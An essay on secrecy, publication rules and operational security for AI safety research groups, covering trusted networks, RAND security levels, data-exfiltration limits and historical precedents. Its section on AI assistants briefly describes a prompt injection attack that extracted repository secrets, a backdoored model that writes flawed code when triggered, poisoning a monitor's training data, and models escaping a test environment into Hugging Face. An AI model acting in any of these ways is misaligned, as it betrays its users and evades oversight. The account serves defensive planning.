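In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would probably prioritise policy and communications over research. It had come to believe that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent disaster, and it wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. The public and politicians had also taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, was the magazine's most-read page for a week. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI described the book and its publicity as unlike anything it had tried before.

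This reversed one of the assumptions behind the 2018 rule. Soares had written then that outreach was not what MIRI did best. MIRI attributed the change to slow progress across the whole field, including groups that published everything, so it doesn't show that secrecy had been a mistake. But an organisation's needs can change, and one that wants to persuade governments has to explain its reasoning to strangers, few of whom will be persuaded by evidence they can't see.

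### A network of trusted researchers

Organisations could also share secrets with each other without making them public. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Soares proposed that interpretability researchers from different organisations promise not to use what they learn to advance the most capable AI, and share freely with others who had made the same promise. He supported interpretability research and thought that the field was not yet close to insights that would make AI significantly more capable, and that closing it then would slow its growth. But he expected that a field successful enough to matter would find such insights before it made AI safe, and would have to be working in private by the time it found them.

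For the interpretability team, this would provide an expert audience that could explain the sluggish parameters without using the trick in a large model. But more people would know the team's secrets. Suppose five groups of ten people each join the network and, as assumed earlier, each person has a 1% chance per year of leaking a secret. A secret that stays within one group has an 82% chance of lasting two years. If all 50 people know it, the chance falls to 37%. A network therefore suits ideas that need input from many people and soon stop being dangerous. Three people could keep the trick to themselves while the network discusses how the mechanism forms.

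Deciding whom to admit to the network is a harder problem, because many of the best interpretability researchers work for companies that train the most capable models. They could promise not to pass on what they learn, but their colleagues may be looking for just such ideas to improve those models, and their contracts may give the company a claim to their own ideas. The network loses much of the field if it excludes these researchers, but if it admits them, the other members have to trust them to keep secrets from their employers.

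One reader suggested making the arrangement more formal, with nondisclosure agreements, a central list of trusted people and organisations, and perhaps a forum off the public internet. The reader expected this to make research less efficient but saw no better option.

Another reader thought Soares had underestimated the downside of closed research because he pictured interpretability as a search for a few big insights. If interpretability is mainly a set of tools, it improves as thousands of people use them, complain and fix small faults, as happened with libraries for training neural networks. A closed network of 50 people can't improve tools this way. This reader would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier if everyone could easily look inside their models and did so. Soares's proposal works fairly well for a discovery like the team's trick, but badly for software that finds induction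 heads.

A third objection is that if cautious researchers slow down and keep quiet, the people who continue to publish and build will be those least worried about safety. The network would then lose influence over how others build AI. Soares accepted that there was a trade-off and left researchers to weigh it.

### When people disagree about the danger

Members of a network will disagree about how AI could go wrong, so one may consider an idea dangerous that another finds trivial. One alignment researcher proposed that people should not share information that would be dangerous to spread if someone else's model of the risk is correct, even if they disagree with that model.

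The case for this rule is that people who rely only on their own judgement will feel free to repeat whatever seems harmless to them. If ten people hear a dangerous idea, and each independently has an 80% chance of recognising the danger, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them won't. One mistaken person is enough to spread the idea, perhaps in a post arguing that it is nonsense. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

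The proposal exempts anything a person already knew or later discovers independently. Without this exception, the rule would let a stranger forbid someone to mention birds by declaring birds an exfohazard. The restriction could also depend on how soon the person would have found the idea anyway, so that someone who would have found it a week later would have to keep it secret for only a week.

A critic objected that the rule still gave everybody a veto. If Alice describes her research to a friend and Bob, who has nothing to do with it, considers it dangerous, why should the friend defer to Bob? Some people think almost everything is dangerous. The discussion ended with a narrower version, in which only the person who passed on the information can bind the listener:

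*If someone who considers X dangerous tells you X, and you would otherwise not have known X before time t, don't tell anyone X before t.*

Bob loses his veto unless he was the one who told the friend. The critic accepted this version but thought it added little to the ordinary courtesy of not repeating what someone wants kept private. But it adds a time limit, which ordinary confidences lack, and makes Alice more willing to talk, because telling the friend shouldn't make her idea spread any sooner.

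The weak point is t, because the listener has to estimate when they would have found the idea alone, and most people find an idea obvious once they have heard it. The listener may also start working on a related question because of what Alice said, reach her result and honestly believe they got there independently. Kwa's team had the same trouble separating its own ideas from Soares's, even though everyone acted in good faith.

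### The physicists who tried it in 1939

Nuclear physicists tried to reach a voluntary agreement of this kind just before the Second World War. By early 1939, they knew that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released at least two more neutrons, these could split further nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at Columbia University in New York, wanted to keep Germany from learning how many neutrons each split released. In February he warned Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that American physicists might ask for restraint in publishing.

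Enrico Fermi, also at Columbia, thought a chain reaction unlikely and disliked secrecy, but he went along with Szilard. In March, the Columbia physicists found the extra neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* so that it could record the date, and asked it to delay printing them. In Britain, Patrick Blackett expected the journals to cooperate.

Joliot-Curie's group had already published its own evidence of extra neutrons in *Nature* on 18 March. When the Americans asked it to hold back further results, it declined, partly because some American findings were already public and the request seemed too late. Columbia then released its papers. On 22 April, the Paris group published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission. The correct figure is about 2.5, but either is enough for a chain reaction. Within days, two groups of German physicists wrote to their government about uranium.

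A second attempt to withhold fission research, in 1940, was more successful. The physicist Gregory Breit arranged for American journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which could ask physicists to delay publication. Louis Turner's argument that uranium could be turned into a new element suitable for a bomb was held back until 1946. Szilard also persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that very pure graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be useful in a reactor. German physicists who tested less pure graphite in 1941 got a discouraging result, and their project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much Fermi's silence mattered, since some Germans understood the problem of impurities and cost also counted against graphite.

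Even when researchers successfully withhold their work, the absence of papers can reveal that the work exists. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from Western journals. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

In 1939, a single group's refusal ended an agreement among physicists to delay publication within weeks. The second attempt was helped by the war and by the fact that almost everything physicists wanted to publish went through a few journals. Those journals also recorded submission dates, so authors lost less by waiting. AI researchers can put a paper online in an afternoon without an editor's approval, and they don't agree on whom they are hiding their work from. A network of trusted groups could still record the dates of members' unpublished papers, so that they can later prove they were first.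 Fear of losing that credit is one of the main reasons people refuse to wait, and recording a date takes almost no effort.

### Review before release at AI companies

Large AI companies employ their researchers, so they can control what gets published in a way that a loose network can't. Anthropic said in *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) that it generally doesn't publish research aimed at making AI more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. It does publish safety research, including a good deal of interpretability work.

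This division by purpose is easy to apply and catches the most obvious leaks, but it would have missed *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, the interpretability paper that helped inspire H3.

Google DeepMind, long known for publishing freely, became more restrictive for other reasons. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that the company had introduced a six-month delay for generative AI papers it considered strategic. Researchers also had to convince several colleagues that a paper should be published. Interviewees said the company was anxious to avoid helping competitors or making its own Gemini models look bad.

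A delay meant to protect profits can still slow the spread of capabilities, since the competitors who would profit from a technique are the same ones who would use it to build more capable AI. How much it slows them depends on how soon they would find the technique anyway. If competitors discover it at a constant rate r per year, a delay of d years sets them back on average by

(1 − exp(−rd)) / r

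| Average time for a competitor to find the technique | Setback from six months' delay | Setback from permanent secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.6 months | 3 months |
| 12 months | 4.7 months | 12 months |

In a fast-moving field, a six-month delay achieves nearly as much as permanent secrecy, and everyone eventually gets access to the research. MIRI's rule had no end date. A fixed delay seems the better choice for a technique that several well-funded companies are probably looking for.

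Outsiders can't tell from a delay in publication whether a company is being cautious or protecting its commercial interests. Safety findings that make the company's product look bad are the most likely to be delayed, and they are often the ones other researchers most need.

### Outside evaluators

Some companies let outside organisations test models before release. These evaluators learn things the public doesn't know, and in return accept limits on what they can say. They can give a company the kind of criticism that Kwa's team received too late, without making the work public.

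METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI gave it sensitive information about the model. METR said in its published report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because of this information, and that METR's other published reports had not needed such approval.

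Readers therefore know about the restriction and can consider it when judging the report, but they can't tell what a less agreeable report would have looked like or whether OpenAI would have approved it. The company has good reason to remove details that would help a competitor train a similar model, but not to change the evaluator's conclusion about whether the model is dangerous. A contract could limit OpenAI's control to the technical details.

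In 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body then called the AI Safety Institute, said it would publish only selected results and keep the details of its methods confidential so that developers couldn't prepare their models for the tests. That May, it reported how five models had performed on questions about chemistry, biology and hacking, identifying each model only by a colour. The report showed other researchers what models of that generation could do, but customers couldn't use it to decide which model to avoid.

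## Protecting models, code and accounts

Nondisclosure agreements and access lists govern what people say, but they don't stop an outsider from logging in with someone else's account. An evaluator that has honoured its agreement with OpenAI for years can still lose the material it covers through one phishing email. A group with secrets therefore also needs technical protection, and how much depends on who might attack it.

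### Two scales of protection

In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, Yudkowsky (2022) graded the operational security of projects that try to build AGI. MIRI released the text, a 2017 draft, almost unedited. Yudkowsky wanted a project to be able to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its code, or enough information to recreate the code within about a year.

Yudkowsky's lowest grade, "token", only requires that random people can't wander through the building. At "improving", a project encrypts its files, members of siloed teams sign nondisclosure agreements, and an amateur couldn't steal the secrets. "Adequate" means that even a major government couldn't steal them unnoticed without an unusual effort. Everyone on the project has passed screening like that for a government security clearance, and the code runs in a guarded server room cut off from outside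 networks. The highest grade, "excellent", requires military-level security. Yudkowsky found it hard to see how a project could seek this without making things worse, because an organisation able to provide that much force might not be trustworthy.

The attackers in these grades jump from a little brother to a major government. Professional criminals fall somewhere between the two and are probably more likely than either to break into a small research group. The members of one small alignment project rated their own security "token" because they had a private code repository, a private chat and some light vetting. When they asked how to improve, a commenter advised them to ignore the grades and first decide what they had that was worth stealing, who would want it and how much inconvenience they would accept.

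The research institute RAND (2024) proposed a finer scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*. It has five security levels, each defined by the attacker that the protection should stop:

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation, at most |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
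| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups on routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Insiders and syndicates share a security level because stopping either takes about the same investment. Insiders have far less money but already have access. The definition of SL5 is deliberately weak, requiring only a plausible claim that the system would stop most operations at that level. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the best state hackers.

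*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five levels to ideas. It lists 44 ways to steal an idea and suggests measures for each level, but warns readers not to treat the measures as a checklist. An organisation can choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for ideas. RAND sees no value in guarding copies of a model that anyone can download, so a group that studies such models can concentrate on protecting its code, notes and accounts.

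### Where companies and small groups stand

Frontier companies don't publish their security level, so outsiders have to guess. Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic, guessed in February 2024 that most were between SL2 and SL3 (Ladish, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*). Since then, Chaver, of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has noted that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all draw on the weights report. This suggests the companies agree on how to describe security, but a company can refer to a level in its policy long before reaching that level.

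In 2025, a researcher at Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour, gave a personal view that the companies were at least several years away from even a reduced version of SL5. The researcher also observed that people in the industry gossip about confidential company information as a pastime. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that most frontier developers might already be taking the measures for levels 1 and 2, and could start on level 3.

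AI companies may not fully meet even level 2. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, researchers at AI companies sometimes still have weights on their laptops, whereas the level 2 benchmark is to keep them only on servers. My best guess is that the leading companies have most of level 2 and part of level 3, which leaves them exposed to a determined state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets requirements for the top level, is only a first revision. Ladish guessed that reaching that level might take a third of a company's budget.

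A group of five to thirty people can reach level 2 and borrow some measures from level 3, which puts it at "improving" on Yudkowsky's scale. Level 2 is mostly ordinary good practice, such as encrypted disks, limited access and a procedure for when people leave. Level 3 also requires monitoring staff for suspicious behaviour and checking their desks and devices at random. In a group of five, the person who reads the monitoring logs is also being monitored, and is probably friends with the other four. Level 3 attackers may also spend more on one operation than the group spends in a year. Few people would spend $1 million to learn how the interpretability team with the 30% saving initialises a small model, so that team can accept the risk.

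### The cheapest measures

Cheap measures are worth taking first because they stop attacks that almost anyone can carry out. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even amateurs could exploit stolen passwords, badly configured systems, careless former employees and malicious software packages. These attacks rely on the victim's mistakes, so they require little skill.

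A hardware login key is a small device that someone plugs in or taps to log in. It works only on the website where its owner registered it, so an attacker with a fake login page gets nothing usable from it. A code from a phone is weaker, because the victim can type it into the fake page and the attacker can then enter it on the real one. If a key costs $50 and everyone needs a spare, a group of five pays $500 and a group of 30 pays $3,000.

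Device management software enforces disk encryption, screen locks and updates on every laptop and phone, and lets the organisation erase a lost device. The updates may matter most, because attackers of all abilities commonly get in through flaws that the manufacturer has already fixed. Neither security keys nor management software helps much once malware is running, because an attacker with remote control of a laptop can wait until its owner has logged in.

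Private repositories that only named people can access, which Conjecture's rules already required for secret projects, require little more than attention. The interpretability team should remove people's access on the day they leave the project, and look for other copies of its trick in old training checkpoints, conference drafts and grant applications. In more than 11% of reported data breaches in the United States, organisations accidentally disclosed the data themselves.

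Code can also contain passwords and keys to an organisation's other systems. About 5.5 of every 1,000 changes saved to GitHub, the code-hosting service, contain an unprotected password or key. At that rate, a group that saves 2,000 changes a year would expose credentials about 11 times. Software that scans each change before it leaves the laptop can catch many of these.

Microsoft owns GitHub, so a group that doesn't want to trust an AI company with its code may prefer to run its own server. But then one of the researchers has to maintain it. If that person is busy with a paper and misses a security update, the code may be less safe than it would be on GitHub.

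### Credentials and software

Software often logs in with an access key instead of a password, and these keys can last for months. A key stolen at a random point in its life will work for another six months on average if it lasts a year, and for another four hours if it lasts eight. Short-lived keys take some effort to set up, because scripts have to request new ones automatically. They are most useful against thieves who collect thousands of keys and try them later, as the people behind the fake OpenAI tool on Hugging Face might have done. A thief who acts at once can still copy a small repository in seconds, so each key should also give access only to what its user needs.

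Vetting software packages takes more time. An AI project may use hundreds of them, many maintained by volunteers. In December 2022, attackers replaced a component of the test version of PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, with a malicious one that collected sensitive data from infected machines. The malicious component was available for about five days. A group that used only versions it had already checked, a practice called pinning, would have avoided it.

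A group that pins software versions and never updates them keeps every known flaw in those versions. It can reduce both this risk and the risk of malicious updates by installing urgent security fixes immediately and waiting a week or two before installing other updates, so that someone else has time to discover a malicious one. Waiting helps less against patient attackers with a strong reason to stay hidden, such as those who compromised XZ Utils, a compression library, in a coordinated effort discovered in 2024.

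Writing everything in-house would avoid relying on strangers' code but introduce new flaws. The Apollo researcher pointed out that a new internal tool has far fewer users to find its faults than a popular public one. Hiring more engineers to write such tools also gives more people the chance to insert a flaw on purpose. A small group has no spare engineers anyway, so it does better to use fewer packages and choose well-known ones.

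Separate computing environments limit the damage when someone installs a malicious package. A team could test unfamiliar code on a rented machine that holds no secrets or keys, and keep its confidential training method in another account. An attacker who got into the rented machine would then find nothing useful there. Someone has to maintain both environments and avoid copying files between them for convenience, which is harder when a deadline is close.

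A company can keep its weights behind an interface that lets people use the model without reading the weights. RAND thinks this suits most uses. But it works poorly for interpretability researchers, who need to see the numbers inside the model.

### What limits on outgoing data can do

A group can restrict how fast data leaves the machines that hold its weights. If S is the size of a file in bytes and R is the limit in bits per second, copying the file out takes

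t = 8S / R

seconds, since a byte is eight bits. Weights usually take up two bytes per parameter. At a limit of 10 megabits per second, the times are:

| What the thief copies | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a trillion parameters | 2 TB | 18.5 days |
| Model with 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 3.1 hours |
| Training script | 5 KB | 4 milliseconds |

The limit protects the trillion-parameter model fairly well, as long as somebody watches the traffic, because the thief has to keep the connection going for more than two weeks. Storing each parameter in half a byte, which usually makes a model only slightly worse, would cut the time to 4.6 days for the large model and from three hours to 47 minutes for the small one. The limit does little to protect the small model, because the thief could copy it in a single night either way.

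A stricter limit would help protect the small model. At 43 kilobits per second, copying the full 14 GB would take a month, though copying the training script would take only one second. Researchers could still type commands and read short results on the server, but they would struggle to copy anything larger off it.

No workable limit on outgoing data protects the script or the idea behind it, which a visitor can learn from the screen without touching the network. RAND makes the same point about a model's architecture, which an engineer can remember. Such limits therefore suit organisations with large secret weights, which most small safety groups don't have.

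The limits also don't stop an attacker from inserting harmful data. The Apollo researcher expected incoming data to be much harder to restrict, since many experiments need large amounts of outside data. An attacker might plant examples in the training data for a monitor (a model that checks another AI's behaviour) so that it overlooks certain actions. For a safety group, this could be worse than theft, because the group might report that a dangerous system was safe.

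### Isolated rooms and networks

The most expensive measures isolate the work from the outside world. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for production systems with no internet connection, and for rooms without Wi-Fi or personal devices, where soundproofing and metal shielding block microphones and radio signals. Staff would need approval to travel abroad and have to report relationships that might expose them to pressure. Level 5 bans remote work on the ideas and lists on-site living quarters.

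Experts with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielding and soundproofing were necessary or worth the money, while those from the intelligence services mostly considered them essential against states. Both groups may be right, because they have different attackers in mind. Criminals who can send phishing emails have no reason to eavesdrop from a nearby building.

A small group can have a modest version of this by keeping one computer offline in a locked room. That would be enough to study a small open model. But all software updates and results would have to move on a portable drive, which can carry malware in and secrets out. The interpretability team would also lose its rented computing power. I think an offline machine makes sense for a group that holds another organisation's secrets or expects to attract a state's attention, but is excessive for protecting a training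 technique the group may publish next year.

### AI assistants and coding agents

An AI assistant that runs on a company's servers sends that company everything the user types, and a coding agent also sends the contents of the files it opens. For a safety group, that may be a company it doesn't want to help. Suppose a researcher asks an assistant why a model trains faster with the team's new starting values. The question reveals the team's core secret to a developer that could test the trick in a very large model. The developer's staff probably won't notice one question among millions, but a team that worries about mentioning the trick to a friend at the company should also worry about typing it into the company's product.

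The company's terms determine what it may do with the question. These can differ between free, paid and business accounts, so the team has to check the current terms for the account it uses, and check again when they change. The team needs to know whether the company trains models on prompts and files, how long it keeps them, and who may read them, for example when investigating misuse. It should also look for exceptions, such as for conversations that a user rates.

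A company that promises not to train on prompts may still store them, and a thief or a court could obtain them. If the company keeps prompts for 30 days and the team uses its assistant every day, its servers always hold a month of the team's work. A shorter retention period reduces what a thief would find, but the team cannot verify that the company deletes anything.

Assistants can also give secrets to third parties. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack on GitHub Copilot Chat that extracted source code and access keys from users' private repositories. The attack used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the assistant will read. The assistant can't reliably tell these instructions from its user's own, so it may follow them, using all the access the user has given it.

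An assistant with access to every repository also defeats siloing within a group. Someone outside a secret project could ask an innocent question about training code and get an answer based on the project's files. At Conjecture, everyone who knew a secret had to be on its access list, and it would make sense to apply the same rule to software that can read and repeat the secret. The simplest way to enforce this is to give each project its own assistant that can read only that project's files.

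Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ban assistants that run on outside servers only at level 4, for developers working with sensitive ideas. Their levels rise with the skill and resources of the attacker, which makes sense for a company whose main worry is theft. A safety group may not want the assistant's developer to have its information, which the developer can get without breaking in. Such a group has reason to keep outside assistants away from its core secrets even if the rest of its security is at level 2.

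An organisation could run an open model on its own hardware, so that its prompts never leave the building. The best open models are too big for most small groups to run. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 1.4 TB of memory even at half a byte per parameter. A model with 30 billion parameters would need 15 GB and fit on one good graphics card, but it would be worse at programming. Renting a larger machine from a cloud company is a compromise, though some of the largest cloud companies also develop AI.

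A local model can have hidden harmful behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Anyone who releases an open model could in principle do the same, so a group should get its models from a developer it has some reason to trust, and review any code the models write.

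For most groups, using both kinds is probably best. The interpretability team could use an outside assistant for plotting, documentation and published methods, and the local model for the few files that contain the trick. Coding agents require more care because they also run commands. The team could run them on the separate machine described above, with short-lived keys and access to only a few websites. That precaution can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's own models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

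### How strict security slows safety research

The Apollo researcher thought many people in AI strongly underestimate how much strict security would slow research, and that safety research might suffer more than capabilities research. Much of today's safety work involves experimenting on the most capable model available, for instance to see whether it can get past a monitor. Giving more people and more types of experiment access to that model makes it easier to steal. A good general theory of alignment would reduce the need for this access, but the researcher didn't expect one for several years.

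Researchers would spend more time waiting for approval to run an experiment, use a new tool or unlock a workspace after a false alarm. If approving each experiment takes one working day, someone whose experiments last one day could do 10 instead of 20 in a month of 20 working days. For experiments that last ten days, the same delay would reduce output by only 9%. Approvals therefore slow quick, exploratory work the most, including much interpretability research. An organisation could avoid some of this delay by approving a whole class of experiments at once.

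Strict security would rule out some experiments. A company that fears the theft of its weights may forbid researchers to take large amounts of data out of the secure network, because the data could contain or reveal the weights. Interpretability researchers often need to take out that much data. A typical model with 7 billion parameters has 32 layers and produces 4,096 numbers in each layer for every token it reads, which is 262 KB per token at two bytes per number. Saving these numbers for about 53,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, produces as much data as the model's 14 GB of weights, so anyone monitoring only the volume of data couldn't tell the experiment from a theft.

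The researcher also expected people to have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and to see fewer results from other teams. They might not be allowed to use the newest models as assistants, since those would be the least trusted. That restriction will be a bigger handicap as the models get closer to human researchers in ability. Morale could also fall, because people who joined to work quickly on an important problem would keep being delayed by security procedures.

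These predictions come from someone who knows the work but gives no measurements. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found similar expectations among their experts, though. Those who called for strong security and those who stressed its burdens generally agreed that security was both necessary and burdensome. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the burden for a particular organisation. Protecting ideas is likely to be more burdensome than protecting weights, because it means restricting conversations and documents across the whole organisation.

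The Apollo researcher nevertheless considered slower research a minimal sacrifice for a company developing technology that could cause extreme harm. This argument is weaker for a small group working on open models, because the group has no dangerous weights to protect and can reach level 2 without delaying its experiments. But if a company invites the group to test an unreleased model, the company decides which experiments the group may run and what data it may take away, and the group has to work at the company's pace.

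## What secrecy costs the research

When a group keeps its research secret, nobody outside can tell it that an idea is wrong or ten years old, and this loss is harder to notice than the hours spent on security approvals. Beren Millidge's August 2023 critique of infohazard rules centred on this loss. According to his CV, Millidge was Conjecture's head of research from September 2022 to May 2023, so he worked under the company's policy from soon after it came out. He wrote that he had entered the field believing in secrecy and had turned against it after seeing it in practice, though he named no organisation.

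By then he had co-founded Zyphra, which he now calls "an open superintelligence company" on his website, where he writes as Beren. His later papers describe hybrid state space models, the same broad family as H3. He probably knows better than most alignment researchers what engineers have already tried, but he also has a professional interest in openness.

### Millidge's argument

The critique makes many complaints, but the main argument is roughly this:

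1. Nobody can criticise an idea they haven't heard, and people who think an idea is dangerous rarely test it. They don't find out whether it works.
2. They also skip the literature search, which seems a waste of time for an idea they don't mean to pursue. Old and mistaken ideas therefore pass for powerful discoveries.
3. Claiming to have a dangerous idea makes a person look both clever and responsible, and nobody can refute the claim, so people make it too often.
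4. Senior people hear more of the secrets, and access to them becomes a sign of rank.
5. Leaders can say that their reasons are too dangerous to share, and so avoid questions.

Millidge concluded that people should call an idea infohazardous only if strong experimental evidence shows that it works in real systems at scale and advances capabilities more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The idea must also be new to the machine learning community, and there should be no reason to expect it to help safety. He accepted that some ideas would meet these conditions, and thought that anyone who found a completely new way to train models 100 times faster should generally keep quiet about it.

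The interpretability team with the 30% saving would fail this test and so could publish. It can't show that its trick works at scale or is new to large companies, and the sluggish parameters are a finding about how networks learn. But almost any small group would fail, because showing that a trick works at scale takes a very large training run, and the companies that could provide one are those the group wants to keep the trick from. The last condition also seems too strict, since even a hundredfold speed-up would probably teach safety researchers something. A more sensible test would be whether publishing would help safety more than capabilities.

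Conjecture instead told staff to treat doubtful ideas as hazardous. Suppose 5% of the tricks that look dangerous in a small model also work in large ones. Given 100 such tricks, Conjecture's rule would hide all of them to keep secret the five that work in large models, while Millidge's would release any that nobody had tested. Hiding all 100 is worthwhile only if releasing a working trick does more than 20 times as much harm as hiding a trick. Millidge in effect thinks that 5% is too high and that people underestimate the harm done by hiding tricks.

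### Can a few trusted readers replace open criticism?

The best reply to his first point is that secret research needs a few good critics rather than thousands. Thomas Kwa's team at MIRI, for example, got useful criticism from a single outside researcher.

The number of readers needed depends on how many experts would notice the problem. If each reader independently has a 30% chance of recognising that an idea is old, five readers will catch it 83% of the time. If each has only a 5% chance, five readers will catch it 23% of the time and 50 readers 92%. A small group is therefore good at catching mistakes that many experts would see. Even then, its members have to know different things, because five friends who read the same forum may all miss a paper that every engineer at a chip company has read.

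Millidge expected that a trusted group would soon have more requests than it could handle. He also doubted that the people a field trusts today will produce most of its future insights. Einstein was a patent clerk, and would have made no progress if a few professors had kept theoretical physics to themselves. Millidge gave a similar example from 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet set off the current boom in neural networks. If the experts at the time had kept every later advance to themselves, most of the people who have since improved the technology would never have entered the field. These examples are stronger evidence that outsiders are needed to build on ideas than that they are needed to check them.

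A literature search requires no trusted readers. Millidge often heard people describe an idea as extremely dangerous, and later learned that it had been in published papers for years, with mixed results. A group could prevent much of this by having someone spend a day searching for an idea before classifying it as secret. A search won't find everything, because researchers seldom publish failures. Millidge suspected that many apparent gaps in the literature exist because doctoral students tried something simple, failed and moved on.

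His evidence is personal observation, and he gave no count of the secrets that turned out to be worthless. He could judge only the secrets people eventually told him, and people may have been more willing to share the weak ones. If another group had found a way to halve the cost of training, he might never have heard about it. I still find his account believable, because most new ideas in machine learning fail, and keeping them secret gives nobody a reason to find out which ones do.

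### Status and rank

Conjecture wrote its policy so that keeping secrets would neither lower nor raise anyone's standing. A written rule can spare people embarrassment when they decline to answer a question, but it can't stop colleagues from being impressed by those who keep secrets. Conjecture's coordinator was also its chief executive, which made it hard to separate access to secrets from rank.

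Biosecurity has had a similar problem. One critic within the effective altruism movement complained that newcomers could only learn what counted as dangerous through private conversations with a few very busy people at one funder. Junior members then tended to defer to senior ones without understanding their reasons.

Most universities, by contrast, reward publication. A doctoral student who withholds a result has one fewer paper when applying for jobs, and a hiring committee is unlikely to give credit for work it can't read. Millidge's point about status is probably true in a small community that already takes dangerous ideas seriously, but much less true outside it.

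A group can also test some of its claims later. When it classifies an idea, it could write down how likely it thinks the idea is to work in large models, then check two years later what others have published. If it gave each of 20 ideas an even chance and only two had turned up in working systems, it would have reason to think it was overrating its ideas, though a few of the other 18 might be good ones that nobody else had found.

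Nonlinear's reading notes summarise an essay arguing that secrecy damages organisations in general. According to the essay, secrecy can work well at first, because people keep the good habits they learned in the open, but leaders who no longer have to justify decisions to outsiders later begin to tolerate waste. The note-taker was sceptical, because the essay gave no examples and private companies develop products in secret without obviously failing. Another reader suggested that profits keep companies disciplined. Safety groups lack that check, because they have no customers whose refusal to buy would expose a bad secret theory.

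### What restrictions did to other research

Economists have measured the effects of restricted knowledge by studying cases in which access changed suddenly. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) examines the US Patent Office's secrecy orders during the Second World War, which covered more than 11,000 patent applications. An inventor who disclosed a secret application risked a fine, prison and the loss of the patent. The office lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once in November 1945, so inventions from 1940 had generally stayed secret for much longer than those from 1945.

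Gross compared secret patents with others in the same technical class and filing year by checking whether any later patent cited them. He then checked whether the difference between the groups changed with the filing year. The last column of the table covers patents whose owners had no war-research contracts.

| Year of filing | Extra wait for a secret patent | Chance of a later citation, relative to secret patents from 1940 |
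|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 years | (baseline) |
| 1941 | 2.3 years | +2.6 points |
| 1942 | 1.3 years | +4.8 points |
| 1943 | 0.8 years | +8.6 points |
| 1944 | 0.4 years | +6.9 points |
| 1945 | 0.2 years | +12.9 points |

Only the citation differences for 1943 and 1945 are statistically significant, but the trend is consistent with longer secrecy reducing follow-up work. About 86% of these patents received at least one citation, so Gross describes the difference for 1945 as nearly 15%. That difference came mostly from patents that other inventors filed three or four years later, and then it faded. Inventors seem to have lost a few years of follow-up work rather than forgotten the ideas permanently.

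Gross found no detectable effect of secrecy among war-research contractors or in the full sample. Contractors could ask permission to describe a secret invention to reliable people who needed it, especially military suppliers. The result for contractors is encouraging for anyone who favours sharing among trusted groups, but contractors also had the government as a customer, which may have kept their research going anyway.

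The secrecy also seems to have kept the inventions out of public view. Gross tracked technical words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. Words from secret patents became noticeably more common in other patents and in books only from 1945, when the office lifted the orders. This evidence can't show what foreign spies learned.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Murray and colleagues, 2016) studied a case in which access to laboratory mice became easier. The chemical company DuPont controlled broad patents on two ways of engineering the mice. According to lecture slides from the Collège de France, DuPont imposed strict licences even on academics and claimed royalties on what their research led to. In the late 1990s, the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with DuPont that made these mice cheaper for academics to use. Other mice, including those with spontaneous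 mutations, were already freely available, so they could serve as a comparison group.

Easier access to engineered mice brought in new researchers and widened the range of research, without reducing the number of new mice created. The last result matters because the usual argument for restrictions is that people will create less if they have to share. The new researchers matter even more for AI safety, because a list of trusted colleagues drawn up in advance would probably have left many of them out.

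After 1914, the First World War and a boycott of scientists from the Central powers interrupted the international exchange of results. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) found that scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad became less productive relative to those who had relied on leading research from home. Productivity fell twice as much among scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as among those who had relied on the top 3%. A policy that releases minor results and withholds important ones, which MIRI's 2018 rule risked becoming, may therefore do more damage than one would expect from the number of papers withheld.

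### Do these results apply to AI safety?

The sizes of these effects don't apply to AI safety groups, so the 15% difference is not an estimate of the harm done by Conjecture's policy. The Patent Office took away inventors' chance to profit as well as their right to publish, DuPont's licences restricted physical animals, and the war interrupted whole national literatures. A safety group that keeps one training trick secret imposes a much smaller restriction.

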